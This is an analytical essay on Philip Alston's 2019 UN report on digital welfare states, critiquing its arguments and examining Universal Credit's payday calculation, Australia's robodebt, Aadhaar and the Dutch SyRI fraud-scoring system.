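# Philip Alston's 2019 United Nations report on the digital welfare state

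## What is the report, and what does it argue?

A "digital welfare state" is a system of public benefits and services that relies increasingly on digital data, for tasks ranging from checking applicants' identities to detecting fraud after benefits are paid. In October 2019 Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University, addressed the subject in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, a 23-page report to the United Nations General Assembly (UN document A/74/493). Alston (2019) wrote that these systems use technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish", and warned of a grave risk of "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". He uses "welfare" as a synonym for social protection, without the scorn the word often carries.

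### The office and the inquiry

Alston wrote the report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. The UN Human Rights Council gives each Special Rapporteur a theme or a country to examine. FIDH's *the special procedures of the human rights council*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups, describes the experts as independent and unpaid. Northeastern University School of Law's *special procedures* explains that they serve for at most six years, in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their countries. Alston took the post in 2014 and was due to leave it on 30 April 2020, so this was the last report he presented to the General Assembly in person.

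A Special Rapporteur's findings do not bind states. Ronny Patz, a UN specialist cited in Kayser-Bril's *UN special rapporteur on digital technology and social protection* (2019), holds that rapporteurs write much more for public opinion than for diplomats, and that it is unclear whether this moves governments. Alston told a public forum on 16 October 2019 that media impact requires "some lines that grab the attention of the public and of the reporters", according to NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia*, which gives the zombie simile as an example. He added that human rights advocates had long assumed that governments would fall into line if someone spoke the truth loudly enough, and that this had "very limited traction".

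The report builds on Alston's official visits to the United States in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2018, where he had noted the growing use of digital tools in social protection. Two consultations followed. In February 2019 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, brought 30 European organisations together with him for a day in Berlin. The Fund's *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political* records one participant's observation that claimants give up some civil and political rights to exercise social ones. Alston's report likewise describes a risk that people must surrender their privacy to receive social security. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy sponsored the second meeting, in April.

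A formal call for contributions brought in about 60 submissions from 34 countries. They came from 22 governments and from civil society organisations, national human rights institutions, academics and individuals. Alston prepared the report in close collaboration with Christiaan van Veen, who directed a project on digital welfare states and human rights at New York University. In his statement to the General Assembly, Alston called van Veen his "trusted adviser from the beginning" and complained that UN custom prevented him from naming the officials who had done so much of the work.

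### From neutral improvement to reversed accountability

Alston begins by noting that governments call the change "digital transformation" and present it as a way to give citizens faster service and more control over their dealings with the state. He thinks this neutral language hides a political project. Digitisation has often come with deep cuts in the welfare budget, a smaller pool of people who qualify, the loss of some services, stronger sanctions and more intrusive "conditionality", which means paying benefits only to people who behave in a prescribed way. Ministers justify these changes as ways to improve efficiency, target benefits or root out fraud, and the software makes them seem scientific. Alston warns that digitisation could become a "Trojan Horse for neoliberal hostility towards welfare and regulation". He adds that governments impose conditions and intrusions on poor people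 that nobody would accept if officials first tried them on the better-off.

Alston's central argument is that the digital welfare state tends to reverse the accountability between state and citizen. International law recognises a right to social security, which he reads as making the state accountable to citizens for an adequate standard of living. The digital welfare state tends instead to treat people as applicants who must convince the authorities that they are deserving, meet the criteria, have fulfilled every obligation and have no other means of support. They must do most of this online, whether or not they have the skills. Meanwhile, governments can see more of their citizens' lives without becoming any more transparent themselves.

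Fraud detection makes the imbalance worse. Alston grants that fraud and error can cost very large sums, but he says governments often overstate the problem. According to a submission from the Netherlands, much apparent fraud comes from confusion, complexity and the inability to correct mistakes. An authority that compares enough databases will find inconsistencies it can use against people, and it can keep finding them because digital records can be kept indefinitely.

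Alston then lists seven ways in which such systems can harm dignity, four of which are central to his argument. Software applies its rules even when a claimant missed an appointment because of urgent caring duties, or could not understand a letter because of a disability. Claimants receive decisions in a form that gives them no chance to question them or ask what they mean. Systems respond slowly to emergencies, and Alston gives the examples of an older person whose payment suddenly and inexplicably shrinks and a single parent who cannot leave a child at day care because the digital identity card does not work. When machines replace staff, claimants lose the human contact and compassion that some of them need. The other three are electronic questionnaires that further disadvantage vulnerable people, arrangements that let onlookers see that a person relies on benefits, and technologies that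 work on averages and so suit majorities best.

### Companies, ethics codes and law

Private firms design, build and sometimes run large parts of these programmes. Alston writes that they do so in an "almost human rights-free zone". Confidentiality clauses, intellectual property claims and gaps in freedom of information law usually prevent outsiders from finding out what a given firm did. He blames both governments and the industry for the lack of regulation. He summarises the case against regulating in four propositions and rejects each one.

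- Innovation requires freedom from regulation. Alston replies that this puts a handful of executives in the place of legislators, with the power to choose the direction in which societies move.
- There are no universal values to regulate by. He quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who asked how the world could agree on ethics for computers when it cannot agree on philosophical questions for people. Alston answers that governments worldwide have accepted human rights standards, many of them as binding law, and that courts and expert bodies have worked out their meaning over half a century or more.
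- Governments are too slow and clumsy. The same complaint is open to banks, airlines and drug companies, Alston says, yet only for big technology firms have governments retreated so far into self-regulation.
- The free market is the best regulator, so public accountability is unnecessary. Alston points to the industry's anti-competitive conduct and to its scandals of recent years.

The second reply is the strongest because it rests on treaties that states have signed. The third has less support. Alston adds that there is no empirical evidence that innovation and regulation are fundamentally incompatible, but he cites no study on either side.

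Technology companies had responded to calls for regulation with codes of ethics. Alston dismisses these codes as open-ended, adaptable to the industry's needs and lacking any enforcement mechanism, with only token references to human rights, if any. He had put the reason more plainly after his visit to Britain, in a passage that Kingsbury (2022) uses as the epigraph to *Human Rights in a Use Case World*. Ethical concepts such as fairness, he said, have no agreed definition, whereas human rights are law. He therefore argues that voluntary codes are not enough and that law must govern these systems.

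Alston does not spell out the dystopia until paragraph 77. There, authorities use "unrestricted data-matching", the comparison of records held by different bodies, to "expose and punish the slightest irregularities" in claimants' files, while carefully sparing the well-off. Ever finer surveillance lets them monitor claimants around the clock. They impose conditions on claimants that undermine their choices about sex and reproduction, food, alcohol, drugs "and much else", and they can impose highly punitive sanctions on those who step out of line. Alston thinks governments can still avoid this future if they change course "significantly and rapidly".

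### What Alston wants instead

Alston says that digital technologies have "huge potential" and that there is little doubt the future of welfare will involve them, but he opposes a digital-only future. He finds that policies that begin as "digital by default" usually become "digital only" in practice. Their designers assume that people have a reliable internet connection, a credit history, documents ready to upload and legible fingerprints. Poor people often lack these, and a lifetime of manual labour, for example, can wear fingerprints away.

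Alston recommends that governments always keep a genuine non-digital option, pair any digital programme with training, equipment and effective online access, and involve the people who will use a system in designing and evaluating it. He also asks for a proper legal basis before a system starts, because without one there is no legislative debate in which the public can shape it. In the last paragraph he goes further, arguing that governments should stop "obsessing about fraud, cost savings, sanctions and market-driven definitions of efficiency" and ask how technology could turn existing or even larger welfare budgets into a higher standard of living, better care for people left behind, and more effective help for those who struggle to find work.

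He presented the report on 18 October 2019 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social, humanitarian and cultural questions. *Statement by Philip Alston* (Alston, 2019) condensed the report into nine concerns and gave far more space than the report had to biometric identity systems, which recognise people by bodily features such as fingerprints. He said that governments had spent 18 billion dollars on national identity systems in the previous year and would spend three times as much in five years. He compared them to the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland*: "digital system first, law later". A press release from the day before, which Scoop (2019) reprinted, was even harsher, saying that such powers in countries with a weak rule of law "should send shudders down the spine".

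Delegates' questions exposed some weaknesses in the report. According to the United Nations' meeting record, *Adequate Housing Vital to Enjoying Decent Living Standards, Expert Tells Third Committee*, Kenya's delegate asked Alston to remove incorrect statements from paragraph 18. The delegate said Kenya's new identity scheme had captured only fingerprints and faces, not DNA or hand geometry. Alston answered by describing a bill that would make the identity number compulsory for a long list of services. That was a serious worry, but it did not address whether the paragraph was accurate. The report says that registration involved providing the wider set of data, while the law school's account says that a 2019 law allowed Kenya to collect it.

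The European Union's representative asked for examples of technology that had been used to fight poverty. Alston names none in the record, but he replied that a system tracking what people on benefits consume could trigger help when it detects a problem, instead of cutting them off, as happens now. That is a real alternative, but it would need much the same monitoring that he fears and would differ only in what officials did with the result. When Eritrea's delegate asked how less digitised countries could avoid systems that impede access, Alston advised them not to rush into buying technology that would soon be out of date. Social Watch's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* added that if donors made digital investment a condition of aid, poor countries might pay for expensive technology with money meant for social services.

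### How well the argument stands up

Human rights groups and lawyers mostly welcomed the report. In Access Now's *United Nations* (2019), a joint statement, seven human rights groups urged governments to heed it. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) adopts its central thesis, that digitising welfare can erode people's rights. Kingsbury, a colleague of Alston's, calls it a "landmark report" in a volume in Alston's honour. These readers are sympathetic to the report, and other sources test its argument better.

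Alston expected to be called one-sided, and Morocco's delegate did ask for more balance between the benefits and the dangers of digital technology. His reply is that there are "a great many cheerleaders extolling the benefits" and too few people urging sober thought about the drawbacks. Henman (2022) gives this some support in *Digital Social Policy*. Henman searched the four leading social policy journals to the end of 2021 and found only 11 research papers with "digital" in the title, abstract or keywords; the *Journal of Social Policy* had published two in fifty years. This neglect is a reason to write about the risks, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits, and Alston never weighs the two. He was a little more generous three months later in OpenGlobalRights' *What the "digital welfare state" really means for human rights*, where he conceded that there is "much to be said"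 for systems that coordinate access to food, schooling and health care.

The link between technology and austerity is harder to defend as it stands. Alston wrote in the report that cuts have often "accompanied" digitisation, but he told the Third Committee that digitisation had "very often been used to promote" them. The second claim is causal, and the report provides evidence only for the first. It contains no comparison with countries that digitised without cutting or cut without digitising, and a government intent on saving money might have cut as deeply with paper forms. This objection is analysis and doesn't come from a published critic. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo who examined the report closely, agrees with Alston in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020) that the automation agenda is mostly about cost savings and efficiency.

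Other research gives stronger support to a narrower claim. Henman describes how networked databases have helped governments attach more conditions to benefits, for instance by letting them withdraw child benefit from parents whose children play truant or lack immunisations. Technology can therefore make a punitive policy practicable. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, examined whether it also pushes governments towards such policies, by coding documents on six American state and county systems at two or three points in each system's life. Similar predictive models were used for opposite purposes. Los Angeles County used one to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a mistake meant only that someone got assistance they might not have needed. Michigan's system for policing unemployment benefits, which Dedyaev counts as the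 same broad type, falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Nine years of lawsuits and legislation and a 20-million-dollar settlement only partly undid the damage.

Dedyaev concludes that institutional design is decisive, especially the choice of who bears the consequences of an error. But he also finds a drift in one direction, since no routine adjustment moved any of the six systems from control back towards support. He attributes this to budgets, which show money saved within the year but not crises prevented. New York's labour department publicised 36 billion dollars of "prevented fraud" but could not document it when the state's auditors asked. Six hand-picked cases coded by one researcher cannot settle the question, and the experimental results from Los Angeles are still unpublished. Even so, the cases fit Alston's more careful statement that welfare technologies "reflect political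 choices made by humans" better than his Trojan Horse metaphor.

Langford's main complaint is that the report doesn't compare digital welfare with what came before it. Public administration was a system of rules and files long before it was digital, and Norway was already calculating housing benefits by computer in 1972. It has always been a means of control and exclusion as well as of help, and human officials bring their own bias, arbitrariness, laziness and error. Langford warns that critics who forget this romanticise a humane state that never existed, and he wants them to minimise danger whether a machine or a person causes it. He also cautions against cherry-picking. Alston cites 1,132 errors in Ontario's benefits software from a 2015 auditor's report, but Langford found little sign of the problem in later audits and asks whether the province had fixed it. Alston's way of gathering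 material makes selective use of evidence more likely, because people who answer a poverty expert's call for evidence tend to report failures and seldom describe a system that pays the right amount on time.

The objection is fair, since Alston gives no error rate for the caseworkers whom the software replaced, and Henman notes that writing rules into code has also helped clarify what citizens are entitled to. Alston does acknowledge the older history, citing Charles Reich's complaint from the 1960s that American welfare recipients faced controls that other citizens did not. Another reply to the objection doesn't depend on error rates. Dedyaev points out that a front-line official can soften a rule for one person, but softening a rule in code requires redesigning the system. A bad rule in code therefore affects everybody at once.

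The weakest part of the report is the section on accountability mechanisms. It consists of a single paragraph, number 75, and a single proposal: governments should legally require technology companies to respect international human rights standards. Alston does not say which body would enforce the duty, what a wronged claimant could demand, or who should check a system before it goes live. Nor does the proposal reach the ministries that order these systems and set their aims, although his own argument puts political choice first. Some guidance lies scattered elsewhere, in the calls for a legal basis, for scrutiny of data and for policies that the public can understand, but an official who wanted to comply would have to assemble it. (This too is analysis, though Langford asks of the remedies as a whole whether they are enough, and thinks claimants will need digital tools of their own, such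 as the website that automated complaints against Australia's debt-recovery scheme.)

Kingsbury doubts that filling in the detail would settle much. He questions whether the usual instruments, such as impact assessments, a human in the loop, audits and duties to give reasons, have much influence on the basic conflicts over resources and poverty. Litigation is also limited, because courts can usually hear claims against an automated system only late in the process or after the harm, and they very rarely reverse a roll-out that is already complete.

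## What did the report find in the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and what happened next?

Alston divides the uses of technology in welfare into six groups and illustrates them with cases from the submissions and from published research.

| Use | What the technology does | A case from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Confirms who an applicant is, often from fingerprints or irises | Aadhaar in India |
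| Eligibility assessment | Decides whether a person qualifies | Ontario's social assistance software |
| Calculation and payment | Works out the amount and pays it, or claims money back | Universal Credit in the United Kingdom, robodebt in Australia |
| Fraud detection | Compares records to find deception and irregularities | SyRI in the Netherlands |
| Risk scoring and need classification | Predicts an outcome or sorts people by need | Jobseeker profiling in Austria |
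| Communication | Replaces letters, calls and meetings with online contact | Sweden's employment service |

Alston describes Universal Credit's earnings feed, robodebt and the Ontario software as "system errors or failures". Only the Ontario software really fits that description. In the British and Australian cases, the software did what officials had designed it to do. The fault lay in the rule or in the law behind it, so improving the code without changing the policy would not have corrected it.

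On risk scoring, Alston notes that a Polish court ruled in 2018 that a scheme for allocating help to unemployed people was unconstitutional, while Austria continued to use an algorithm to decide how much support jobseekers would get. He objects that such scores decide a person's rights based on the behaviour of a group, often by a secret method. His objection is mainly to this rule and would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

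### Universal Credit and the online claim

Alston's most developed example was the United Kingdom. Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, began in 2013 and combines six older benefits in one monthly payment. Alston spent two weeks there in November 2018. According to Computer Weekly's *UN extreme poverty monitor is critical of Universal Credit*, he ended the visit by criticising the welfare department's experimental "test and learn" approach and its decision to make the service "digital by default". His country report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (UN document A/HRC/41/39/Add.1), followed in April 2019. In it he made the much wider charge that the government pursued austerity "more as an ideological than an economic agenda".

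The UK government rejected Alston's criticism. In its *Comments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2019), it regretted the "inflammatory language and overtly political tone" and denied that the reforms were deliberately punitive. It described Universal Credit as a much-needed replacement for a failing system. When the Human Rights Council discussed the visit, the British delegation simply referred members to this written reply. In September 2019, Boris Johnson, by then prime minister, unexpectedly echoed some of Alston's concerns when he warned the General Assembly about round-the-clock surveillance and the difficulty of appealing against a computer's decision. Alston remarked that these warnings were highly relevant to Universal Credit.

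Alston cites a 2019 Lloyds Bank survey to show why online benefit claims exclude people. It found that 11.9 million people, 22 per cent of the population, lacked the essential digital skills for day-to-day life. He writes that an "additional" 19 per cent could not do basic things such as turn on a device. That can't be right, because anyone who cannot turn on a device also lacks the essential skills, so most of the 19 per cent must already be counted in the 22 per cent. The survey also covers the whole population and does not show how many benefit claimants failed to complete a claim.

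Human Rights Watch's 2020 study, *Automated Hardship*, describes claimants' experience more closely. The department was handling about 98 per cent of claims online, but only 38 per cent of applicants had managed to prove their identity through the government's online service. One father told the researchers that he could not read or write and had walked round shops and factories asking for work. Officials wanted the evidence on a computer and sanctioned him three times, halving his payments in those months. The researchers interviewed only 14 claimants, 12 of them in north-east England, so the study does not measure how common such failures are.

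The pandemic produced some evidence in the government's favour. About 3.4 million people applied between mid-March and late June 2020, roughly six times as many as in the same period of 2019, and the department reported that 93 per cent of those who applied in one week in March would receive full payment on time. In a survey by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, 74 per cent of new claimants were satisfied with how the department had handled their claim. A paper system would probably have struggled with so many claims. But the department had also moved 10,000 staff to work on claims, replaced identity interviews with simple questions by telephone and begun calling claimants itself. Human Rights Watch attributes much of the satisfaction to this extra human help, which is close to the non-digital option that Alston had asked for.

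### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit takes its earnings figures from the Real Time Information system, which employers use to tell the tax authority what they have paid each worker and when. The department assigns each claimant a monthly "assessment period" that starts on the date of the claim. For someone who claimed on the last day of August, each period runs from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The software adds up the wages that arrive within the period and reduces the benefit accordingly.

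If a payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday and the employer pays early, two monthly wages can land in one period and none in the next, so the claimant appears well paid for a month and then unemployed.

This would merely make budgeting difficult if the two months cancelled out, but they do not. Parents and people with a limited capacity to work can keep some earnings, the "work allowance", before their benefit falls. *The Social Security Benefits Up-rating Order 2019* (2019) set the lower allowance, for people who also receive help with housing costs, at £287 a month. Above that, the "taper" took away 63 pence of benefit for each pound earned. Take a claimant who earns £1,000 a month and whose maximum award, before any deduction, is £1,200:

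| | One wage in each period | Both wages in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| First deduction | £449.19 | £1,079.19 |
| Second deduction | £449.19 | £0 |
| Total deduction | £898.38 | £1,079.19 |
| First benefit payment | £750.81 | £120.81 |
| Second benefit payment | £750.81 | £1,200.00 |

The claimant loses £180.81, which is 63 per cent of the allowance that went unused in the month without wages. The full loss occurs only if the maximum award is at least £1,079.19, because the department cannot deduct more than the whole award. With a smaller award the loss shrinks, and below £898.38 the claimant gains money over the two months, leaving aside the effect on other benefits.

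Four working single mothers took the problem to court. One, Danielle Johnson, was a school dinner lady who applied for Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) records that a claimant with the same dates and a payday on the last day of the month would have had four periods without wages in 2018. At the 2019 rates, four such losses would cost the claimant in the example about £723. Another of the mothers, Claire Woods, saw her benefit swing from more than £1,000 to £64. She turned down a promotion and later took less skilled work with more convenient paydays, although the government had designed Universal Credit to encourage people to progress at work.

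The two courts ruled for the women for different reasons. The regulations required earnings to be "based on" the amounts received, which the lower court read generously as leaving room for adjustment. The Court of Appeal concluded "with some reluctance" that they left none, because Parliament meant a computer to do the calculation without an official deciding which month each wage belonged to. But it held that the minister's refusal to write an exception was irrational. The government's lawyer had accepted that the result was arbitrary and had no policy reason behind it.

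Officials had argued that a solution would mean either rebuilding the calculator, at a cost of at least £7.35 million, or correcting cases by hand, which would take an hour and a half each. Lady Justice Rose, who thought the problem might affect as many as 85,000 claimants, was not persuaded. She pointed out that weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and that the department had amended its regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The legal scholar Jed Meers used that phrase as the title of a commentary.

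Human Rights Watch blames a "flawed computer model" for the same fault. The earnings feed does leave out the period of work that a wage covers, but the software was applying the regulations as the appeal judges read them. Some employers may also have contributed. The tax authority's guidance told them to report the contractual payday even if they paid early, and following it would have prevented the error for some workers. So the main fault was in the rule. Automation made that fault harder to remove, because officials treated the cost of changing the software as a reason to keep the rule.

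The government changed the rule on 16 November 2020. Osborne explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* that officials may now move one of two wages into a different period, but only for people paid monthly, not weekly or four-weekly. The department relied on staff to make the change by hand and expected claimants to spot and report the problem before payment. Disputes over earlier payments continued, and in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* a tribunal later set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful, the last made twelve days after the new rule took effect.

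### Fraud tools and bank accounts

Alston's 2019 report contains little about machine learning in British welfare. Universal Credit's calculator probably did not use any, as Human Rights Watch found that it followed fixed rules. But the department had told Parliament in its 2017–18 annual report that it was using "cutting-edge artificial intelligence" against organised benefit fraud, without explaining how.

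The department later used a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, the loans that tide claimants over until their first payment. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which the department released late that year in response to a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected for investigation. The department said that staff, not the model, made the final decision. That is a safeguard against wrong refusals, but it does not help someone who waits for money during an unwarranted investigation. The department had also not tested for bias by race, and it blacked out the details that would have shown which ages and nationalities fared worst. In this case the problem lies partly in the software itself, and outsiders still cannot judge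 how large it is.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gave the department a new way to look for fraud and error. The department can now require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. It does not get full bank statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026). The scheme covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, according to a minister's answer of 9 November 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The Act excludes the State Pension, and ministers need Parliament's approval to add any other benefit. The minister said the scheme was in a "test-and-learn phase", wording very close to what Alston had criticised eight years earlier.

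On the same day, Lynch (2026) reported in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* that the Chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of Universal Credit applicants. The powers in the 2025 Act seem to have survived, since the minister was still describing the existing scheme as active. They differ from the "unrestricted data-matching" of Alston's dystopia because Parliament debated them and limited which benefits and data they cover. They resemble it in that banks must search the accounts of people who are not suspected of anything, simply because they claim a benefit.

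### Australia's robodebt

Australian officials wrongly spread claimants' wages over time, which British officials refused to do. Australia's "online compliance intervention", nicknamed robodebt, compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office. If the two did not match and the claimant did not explain why, it divided the year's income evenly among 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The calculation would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the person would appear to have claimed dishonestly or by mistake. The claimant then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

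Alston listed robodebt among the programmes that paid too little attention to legality, and cited its "very high error rates". Within weeks, in November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for debts calculated from averaged income alone. It had asserted about A$1.76 billion in such debts against some 433,000 people. It agreed to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation.

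A royal commission went further in July 2023, calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that departmental lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Although the arithmetic worked as officials intended, Robodebt failed because the averaging rule was unlawful and wrong for people with irregular earnings. Automation let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

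### Ontario and Sweden

The main problem in Ontario was software. The province introduced an adapted IBM package in 2014, and a year later its auditor reported 1,132 errors involving about C$140 million. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to tricks to get fair results for people from the system.

Sweden's employment service had to withdraw an automated system for dealing with jobseekers in 2018, after problems that probably made up to 15 per cent of its decisions wrong. This too looks like a software failure, though Alston does not explain the cause.

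### Aadhaar and the case for inclusion

India's Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system. It gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores a photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan. More than 1.2 billion people had enrolled by 2019, and India had made the number compulsory for many benefits and subsidies.

The argument for Aadhaar is about inclusion as well as fraud. Alston reports that 357 million people in South Asia lacked official identification. People without papers may be unable to claim a benefit or appeal against a refusal, and an identity number accepted everywhere can help them where they used to depend on a village official's word. The World Bank praised Aadhaar for helping willing governments include disadvantaged groups, and more than 20 countries were reportedly interested in copying it. Alston calls this kind of argument an "impressive and by now familiar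 sales pitch", which is a little unfair, since he himself accepts that a verifiable identity is essential for claiming benefits.

His objections are nonetheless serious. India began Aadhaar in 2009 without a statute or a proper cost-benefit analysis, and experts still disagreed about the savings a decade later. Critics also complained of surveillance, weak oversight and new barriers to benefits. Fingerprint readers can fail to recognise manual labourers, who are among the people most likely to need subsidised food. Alston doesn't say how many people gained or lost access through Aadhaar, so his report doesn't show whether it included more people than it excluded.

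Aadhaar had no legal basis until India's Parliament supplied one in 2016. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld the system, holding that registration was a minimal intrusion on privacy and that getting benefits to the right people was "naturally a legitimate State aim". The majority let the state demand Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from relying on the same law to demand it. The court declined to reopen the case in 2021. The remaining dispute is about the rule that makes the number compulsory and what officials do when a fingerprint check fails.

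Kenya's High Court was stricter about a similar scheme. In January 2020 it barred the government from collecting DNA and location data for the Huduma Namba identity system, and ruled that the roll-out could continue only with proper regulations in place.

### South Africa's two disputes

South Africa pays social grants to about a third of its population. In 2012 its social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services, a subsidiary of the technology company Net1, to distribute them. The firm recorded claimants' fingerprints and, at first, their voices. Claimants received debit cards linked to bank accounts. The contract, the company's fees, the use of personal data and deductions from the grants all caused controversy. Alston describes how private card schemes can steer people on benefits towards commercial financial products.

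The Constitutional Court had already declared the contract invalid in 2013 because of defects in the tender. It let the company carry on, since stopping at once would have left millions of people without money, and had to extend the arrangement in 2017 because the agency had no replacement ready. The agency moved payments to the Post Office in 2018 and kept biometric cards. The main problems appear to have been the unlawful purchase and the state's dependence on the supplier, rather than the fingerprint technology.

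A newer dispute is over who qualifies for a small monthly relief grant, initially 350 rand, that the government created in 2020 for people with almost no income. People had to apply online, and an automated process checked them against government databases and their bank accounts. Campaigners argued that the checks counted loans and money from relatives as regular income, and so rejected destitute people.

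In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed. It found several of the grant's regulations unlawful and unconstitutional, including the online-only application and the broad definition of income used in the bank checks. Under that definition, a loan from a neighbour was a reason to refuse someone the 350 rand. As with Universal Credit, the judges objected mainly to the rules that officials had given the computer. The government sought leave to appeal.

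## How did the Dutch SyRI system work, and why did a court stop it?

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* ("system risk indication"), was a Dutch legal and technical arrangement for linking government records to find people worth investigating for fraud. Alston discusses it only briefly in his report to the General Assembly, where, as Kayser-Bril notes, it is one of dozens of examples. He argued against it more fully in two other documents in the autumn of 2019, a press statement and an amicus brief (a submission by someone who is not a party to the case) to the court in The Hague that was hearing a challenge to SyRI.

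### What Alston told the court

The press statement was titled "The Netherlands is building a surveillance state for the poor". The brief was more measured. In a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law, Alston wrote that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest".

The plaintiffs had sued mainly over privacy, and Alston added an argument about the right to social security. According to Leijten's *The Dutch SyRI Case*, Alston relied on the UN committee that oversees economic and social rights, which accepts cuts to a person's benefits only on reasonable grounds, with due process and under national law. SyRI fitted this standard badly because benefit claimants could not see how the system turned their records into a score, although the score could lead to an investigation and eventually a sanction. Alston also argued that benefit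 claimants have a right "not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring", since only a small percentage of them commit fraud.

Alston's most quoted line, cited in the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* (2020), compares SyRI to "fraud inspectors knocking on every door in a certain area". He added that nobody examined people in better-off areas this way, as DutchNews.nl reported in *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). SyRI was less intrusive than door-to-door inspections in one respect, because officials never saw the names of most residents whose records the software checked. But it was also harder to notice or object to than an inspector at the door.

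Alston used a Dutch example to support his general claim that governments try out on poor people what better-off people would refuse. Van Veen, his adviser, wrote for OpenGlobalRights that the brief contrasted SyRI with similar systems for detecting tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes. Those systems met fierce opposition and soon disappeared.

### From water bills to a statute

Dutch agencies were linking records long before Parliament passed a law on SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces the practice to a 2003 agreement between public bodies to fight fraud together. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, officials in 65 municipalities used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance. Very low use could suggest that a claimant who reported living alone was living with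 a partner elsewhere. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators built a separate environment, which they called the "black box", for linking records and developing risk profiles. They closed it in 2010.

Between 2008 and 2014, joint teams of officials ran 160 anti-fraud projects and used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 of them. They focused on particular neighbourhoods in 19 of the 21 projects they completed.

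Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from 1 January 2014, and a government decree later that year filled in the details. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both objected that the proposals barely limited the personal data officials could collect, but Parliament adopted the legislation without debate. Van Veen reports that when a newspaper later asked several legislators about their part in it, they had trouble remembering. SyRI had the legal basis Alston asks for in his report, but not the public debate he expected to come with it.

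### How a project worked

1. Two or more public bodies formed an alliance. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could all take part. They sent the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment a request stating the project's aim, the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted to use.
2. A national steering group advised the minister, who approved the project and announced it in the Government Gazette.
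3. The agencies sent their records to the Information Bureau, a private foundation. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, a step called pseudonymisation, and linked the records. It kept a separate key showing whom each code stood for.
4. Software compared the linked records with a set of risk indicators and awarded points for each match. The bureau used the key to restore the identities of those who reached a cut-off score, and sent their records to the ministry.
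5. Analysts at the labour inspectorate, which belongs to the ministry, looked for false alarms and decided who was worth investigating. The ministry had to destroy the records of everyone else within four weeks of completing the analysis.
6. The minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on each remaining person or company. Police and prosecutors could ask for it too. The report could stay in a register for two years, but nobody had to tell the person about it. People found out only if they asked to see the register or if an investigation followed.

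Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the government was wrong to describe the analysis as anonymous, because anyone with the key could reverse the codes.

The following example uses three invented residents. The points and the cut-off of seven are also invented, because the real ones were secret. The indicators come from illustrations that the government gave to Parliament or the court.

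| Indicator | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple (6 points) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a bank account with savings that the tax authority knows about and the municipality does not (4 points) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Has several lock-up garages and has registered several vehicles in a short time (3 points) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
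| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **3** |
| **Passed to the ministry?** | No | Yes | No |

Resident B might be hiding wealth, or might have inherited a brother's savings, garages and cars and forgotten to tell the municipality, while Resident A might be cheating and still escape notice. The score counts discrepancies and cannot measure intent. That mattered in the Netherlands because the authorities enforced social security law against honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, as Tijmen Wisman, who chaired one of the claimant organisations, told the Asser Institute.

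The State's lawyers explained that the points given to a circumstance depended partly on how unlikely it was, with rarer circumstances earning more. But if one honest claimant in a thousand has three garages, and so does one dishonest claimant in a thousand, having three garages is not evidence of fraud. An indicator is useful only if it is more common among people who commit fraud. The State assured the judges that the inspectorate had verified this in practice, but did not show them how.

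### Five projects in poor districts

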